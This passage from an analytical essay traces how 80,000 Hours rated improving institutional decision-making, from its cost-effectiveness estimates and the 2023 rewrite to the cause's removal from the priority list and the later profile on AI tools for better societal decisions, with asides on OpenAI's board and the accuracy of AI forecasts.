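| People already at work | 1,000 | 100 |
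| Gain from one more person | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

The high figure is a hundred times the low one, or four points on the logarithmic scale that 80,000 Hours used in 2017. Two of those points come from uncertainty about scale and two from uncertainty about the number of people. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because 80,000 Hours gave a single figure for solvability, the hardest factor to estimate. If doubling the effort might solve anywhere from 0.3% to 3% of the problem, the range would be a thousandfold. The organisation's descriptions of solvability don't help much either, because it now called progress moderately feasible but in 2017 had given 1% per doubling as its example of a problem where progress is slow.

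On the other hand, the extremes of the range may combine estimates that don't belong together. If the field has only 100 people because it is defined narrowly, perfecting that narrower work should also be worth less. Pairing 100 people with a gain of 0.1% gives 1 in 10 million per person, and so does pairing 1,000 people with a gain of 1%. Settling on one definition might therefore remove much of the range, which is a good reason to care about the dispute over scope.

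The scale estimate could also be wrong altogether. The Effective Institutions Project thought it might be possible to cut an 8% risk of existential disaster by 1.2 percentage points, which would raise the chance of avoiding disaster from 92% to 93.2%. If nothing else changed, the expected value of the future would rise by about 1.3%. That is more than 80,000 Hours expected from near-optimal decisions at every important institution, even though the project was considering only a realistic effort to improve 41 institutions.

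A hundredfold range can still distinguish between problems that differ greatly. On these figures, another problem is at least ten times better to work on if one more person would gain 1 part in 100,000 of the future's value, and at least ten times worse if the gain would be 1 part in a billion. But the range is too wide to show that this problem is only slightly less pressing than another, which is what the two tiers expressed. Errors that affect every problem equally, such as a mistake about how valuable the future will be, cancel out in a comparison, but errors about how many people work on this problem or how much they can achieve do not.

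In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, 80,000 Hours estimated that around 300 people were working directly on the problem. Its estimate for institutional decision-making was 100 to 1,000 people, so that problem might have been three times as neglected as AI or less than a third as neglected. Because these estimates didn't establish which problem was more neglected, the case for ranking AI higher had to rest on its scale or solvability.

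The verbal ratings were no easier to use. In *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, a reader asked why AI ranked above nuclear security, and both above factory farming, when the summary ratings of all three looked comparable. A reader of the late 2022 profile could have asked the same about institutional decision-making and would not have found an answer in the published estimates.

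## The 2023 rewrite and the removal from the priority list

Koehler's March 2023 rewrite was partly an experiment with smaller, faster edits, because 80,000 Hours had pages that needed work but no time for big research projects on them. In the forum post announcing the new text, she said the old one was confusing, out of date and overconfident, and that its opening felt a bit unrealistic.

The confusion came partly from the term "improving institutional decision-making", which can cover so many things that readers understood the problem very differently. Koehler also blamed 80,000 Hours for not saying which parts it thought most promising. The organisation had no strongly developed views on this, because people who had thought about the question disagreed and it did not know who was right. Even so, the old text had a confident tone and mostly highlighted forecasting, structured analytic techniques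 and behavioural science.

Her solution was to admit that 80,000 Hours wasn't sure what the cause consisted of, and to describe several options that looked promising to 80,000 Hours and the people she had asked for advice. That dealt with the overconfidence better than with the confusion, because readers who had been confused in 2022 still had no definite answer.

The working copy begins with a general point about how solving problems depends on understanding them, instead of with Iraq. Koehler also dropped the estimates of how much the future would improve with better decisions and how much doubling the effort would achieve. The only number left in the summary was the guess that 100 to 1,000 people worked full time on the most promising kinds of work.

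The overall rating was still "Recommended", which put the problem below the top areas, as it did in *Great power conflict*, another 80,000 Hours profile. But 80,000 Hours expressed more doubt in the new text than the rating suggested. It wrote that, with so little agreement on what to do, it had "some scepticism" that the issue was as pressing as better-defined problems like AI safety and nuclear risk. The cause had shared a tier with nuclear security in 2022, so this suggested it might now belong in a lower one.

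### The five areas

The new text names five partly overlapping kinds of work that might be especially valuable, and gives reasons to doubt each of them.

| Area | What it might achieve | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Better predictions of complex or unprecedented events | Unproven more than a few years ahead, and institutions may not use it |
| Prediction markets and aggregators | A shared estimate that people on all sides accept | Few large markets exist, and a price can move without anyone knowing why |
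| Decision-making science | Less bias and better group judgement | Many organisations already use these methods |
| Corporate governance | Less pressure for profit at companies with dangerous technology | Education about the risks might work as well |
| Government processes | Faster decisions in emergencies and more weight for future generations | Reformers need detailed knowledge of where the bottlenecks are |

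80,000 Hours cited the slow arrival of rapid COVID-19 tests in the US as a case where better emergency procedures might have helped, though it did not know where the bottleneck had been. It cited Wales's commissioner for future generations as an example of protecting future people.

The text also includes a useful test for choosing between the five, which is whether the economy would solve the problem without help from altruists. Many businesses would pay for better predictions, so the fact that forecasting methods and prediction markets had not spread further could be evidence that they don't work very well. American gambling law partly explained the limited spread of prediction markets, but that obstacle has since shrunk. A federal court let the exchange Kalshi list election contracts in 2024, and the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes the business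 as having gone from "semi-illegal" to a multi-billion-dollar industry. No company profits from making governments consider future generations, and few would pay to restrain their own pursuit of profit. By this test, the case for altruistic work was strongest in corporate governance and government reform, which the old profile had hardly covered.

The practical advice didn't follow that reasoning, and it changed much less than the account of the problem. Koehler kept the four kinds of work from the late 2022 text. 80,000 Hours used calibration training, structured techniques and ways of combining expert judgements as examples, explaining that it knew more about formal methods like these. The researchers it named included Tetlock, the prediction-market advocate Robin Hanson and George Wright. Readers persuaded by the section on corporate governance would have found little advice beyond working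 at companies creating transformative technologies or at the agencies that regulate them.

### How far the rewrite turned to AI

Many of the new examples are about AI. To show how hard it can be to tell good actions from bad, 80,000 Hours asked whether research on cutting-edge AI models raises or lowers the risk from AI. It suggested better surveys of experts on AI and biological risks, and said that some of the best work might be specific to one problem, such as forecasting AI development.

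Its most detailed example of a useful forecast was also about AI, and came from the organisation's own planning. Most work on reducing the risk from transformative AI will do more good before such systems exist. It would make sense to help mid-career professionals switch fields if the systems were about to arrive, since these people already have experience, but younger people would have time to train if the systems were a few decades away. 80,000 Hours consulted surveys of experts, the forecasting group Samotsvety and a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing power transformative AI would need. It concluded that there was a decent chance younger people would have enough time to contribute.

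The profile was still a general one, though it discussed AI a good deal. Forecasting comes first and gets the most space, AI companies appear mainly under one of the five headings, and the text also discusses pandemics, war and climate change. 80,000 Hours used climate change to illustrate its earlier advice about working on an urgent problem directly. It made an exception for work that both improves institutional decisions and addresses an urgent problem. Good governance at companies developing high-stakes technology, for example, would improve decisions and might also be among the best ways to reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

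### OpenAI's board

The governance example was OpenAI, where a nonprofit's board controlled the commercial company. The aim was to stop profit from taking precedence over OpenAI's stated mission, that general AI systems should benefit all of humanity. 80,000 Hours was unsure whether this did enough to prevent harm, and took seriously the concern that OpenAI might be feeding an arms race, but it thought the arrangement was better than a traditional company's. Tasha McCauley, an 80,000 Hours trustee, was on OpenAI's board, and the draft disclosed this in a footnote. Readers needed to know about the connection because 80,000 Hours was cautiously praising a structure in which one of its own trustees held power.

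Eight months later, in November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Altman was back within a week, and McCauley left the board. The nonprofit had the legal right to remove the head of the company, but it couldn't enforce that decision when the staff could work elsewhere. A reformer who looked only at the company's legal documents would have overestimated the board's power.

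The nonprofit's formal control was too weak to prevail in a dispute with the whole workforce, but it gave public officials a reason to intervene. In November 2024, 80,000 Hours released a podcast episode titled "Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit". OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, and the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors.

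This history fits the profile's view that governance matters and that nobody is sure which reforms work, and including it would have improved the profile. The live page still uses OpenAI as its example, in nearly the same words, but mentions neither the dispute nor the restructuring.

### Forecasts of AI progress

80,000 Hours had a second doubt, which later events can help to check. It wrote that nobody had yet shown that people can reliably do much better than chance at predicting the answers to complex questions, or events more than a few years away, such as when, if ever, AI will transform the economy.

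Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, later scored a set of AI forecasts against 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
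|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
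| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most about the two test scores, so the typical forecast was even further out. Only the maths forecast in the table is truly long-range. A median date of 2054 leaves plenty of room for an earlier result, so one surprise would not prove the researchers were badly calibrated, but several misses in the same direction are harder to excuse.

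Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd thinks his own estimate for AI companies' revenue may turn out too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a different group, whose median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly good. They expected a FrontierMath score of 40%, and the result was 40.7%, but they were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Strangely, this group's forecast for 2025 was higher than Todd's forecast for a year later, so the choice of forecaster can matter as much as the time horizon.

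Todd's errors also had two correctable causes. In early 2025 he did not know whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can be as big an advance as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he fixed both mistakes.

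80,000 Hours was right to be cautious, but it was cautious about the wrong time span. People with excellent records on geopolitical questions were wrong about AI within two years. The superforecasting experiments measured skill on questions where past events are a fair guide, and AI was departing from its past trend.

Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that by November 2026 AI systems equalled or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, which makes the exception more striking. But that summer, top forecasters, both human and AI, had given only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

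Alexander also describes a weakness in AI forecasting that matters more for government. A minister choosing a policy needs a conditional forecast, which estimates what will happen if the government adopts that policy. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. If a bad economy makes voters choose the opposition, the opposition's victory will predict a bad economy without causing one. The institute is studying this with a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Nobody can do that with a real policy, so strong results on ordinary questions don't yet show that these systems can give ministers the advice they need.

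### Off the list

80,000 Hours kept the cause among its top problems for two years after the rewrite. In late 2024 it sorted its list into three categories: the most pressing problems, emerging challenges and other pressing problems. Its *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* explains why factory farming moved up the rankings and climate change moved down, but does not discuss institutional decision-making. A site menu that 80,000 Hours used between November 2024 and June 2025 listed "Improving decision making" last of eight "Top areas to work on".

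Last place may not mean much, because the final three entries were all "meta" problems, which matter mainly because they help people solve other problems. The other two were global priorities research and building effective altruism. The simpler categories also put the cause in the same group as AI. In 2022 it had been one tier below AI, and it moved up even though the profile was now written with less confidence.

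On 20 March 2025, Niel Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the organisation would put its proactive effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. 80,000 Hours thought it plausible that companies would build it by 2030. Existing articles would stay online. In its current problem list, 80,000 Hours dates the decision to April 2025 and says that it no longer actively investigates issues unrelated to advanced AI, and that its views on them are unlikely to stay current.

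80,000 Hours removed improving institutional decision-making from its priority list on 26 June 2025. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, it said it was removing all three meta problems for simplicity and clarity. It explained that they had always been hard to rank against the problems they were meant to help with, and that they repeated material elsewhere on the site. It still considered such work very important and noted that its own strategy was meta. The articles stayed up, and its career reviews included guidance for readers interested in improving institutions.

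Better decision-making was hard to rank against other problems, because a list that includes both better decisions and the problems they help to solve is bound to count some benefits twice. 80,000 Hours also applied the rule to building effective altruism, which was close to its own work, so it wasn't singling out a cause it had lost faith in. But the comparison was just as awkward in 2017, so this reason can't explain why the organisation acted in 2025. The new strategy probably explains the timing. 80,000 Hours presented the whole update as in line with that strategy, and in the same update it added a profile on AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list.

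### AI tools for better decisions

80,000 Hours returned to a version of the cause within months, publishing the profile *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* on 17 September 2025. The profile covers building AI tools that help people understand the world and cooperate. It draws heavily on work by the research organisation Forethought, and Koehler and Lizka Vaintrob gave input. By July 2026 the menu on the 80,000 Hours site listed "AI-enhanced decision making" under "Emerging priorities".

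Whittlestone's 2017 case rested on the size of the disasters that institutions must prevent. In the newer article, 80,000 Hours added a concern about speed, writing that AI might "compress a century of progress in a decade", so that governments would have months for decisions that once took years. The proposed remedy also changed, from relying mostly on human forecasters to developing software, including AI fact-checkers, forecasting systems and, more speculatively, tools for reasoning about ethics.

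It also gives coordination equal prominence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that leaders often choose war over a less destructive settlement because they find it hard to share information or make commitments that others can trust. Better estimates on each side may not solve that, but AI might, either by impartially checking whether both sides are keeping an agreement or by searching a huge number of possible deals for one acceptable to everyone. In a case like Iraq, tools for estimation would give policymakers a more accurate probability that the weapons existed, while tools for coordination would look for an inspection that both governments trusted.

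The biggest difference is in why an extra person would matter. In 2017 the main reason was that the field was neglected. By 2025 large companies were racing to build AI that reasons well, and 80,000 Hours accepted that many useful tools might appear anyway. It argued that an extra worker could make them appear sooner, before the most dangerous AI systems. The scientific basis of mRNA vaccines, for example, existed by the mid-2000s, but the COVID-19 vaccines did not arrive until almost a year into the pandemic. Getting a verification tool a few months earlier might allow a safety agreement while there was still time for one.

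The value of the work therefore depends heavily on timing. A tool that arrives three months early helps only if an important decision falls within those three months and the tool changes it. If the work also speeds up dangerous AI, some of the gain disappears. 80,000 Hours replied that a small project adds very little to the billions already going into AI, and that people can choose safer projects, such as fact-checking.

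Developments in AI forecasting have since given the sceptics some support. Alexander says that start-ups have built the best AI forecasters and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. 80,000 Hours had expected the market to build forecasting tools for profitable uses like trading, and advised people to look for gaps it would leave. Testing conditional forecasting and getting institutions to adopt the tools both look like such gaps. The article treats adoption as one task among several, but institutions have often left good forecasting methods unused, which suggests that adoption deserves more emphasis.

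The article also addresses Vaintrob's worry about harmful institutions. 80,000 Hours guessed that truly malicious people are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed cooperation. It also wanted many institutions to have the tools, so that no single group gained a dangerous advantage. This is a reasonable answer to concerns about malice, which Vaintrob's example of factory farming doesn't depend on.

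80,000 Hours rated the area "Sometimes recommended" and wanted only perhaps a few hundred more people to take this path, preferably entrepreneurial ones who cope well with ambiguity. The older profile is still online with its rating of "Recommended", so the cause on the list has the weaker endorsement, though the two ratings come from different years and may not be comparable. Tools that improve decisions in general are as "meta" as the work 80,000 Hours removed in June, and just as hard to rank against pandemics or war. Their advantage is that they fit the new strategy and give people something definite to build.
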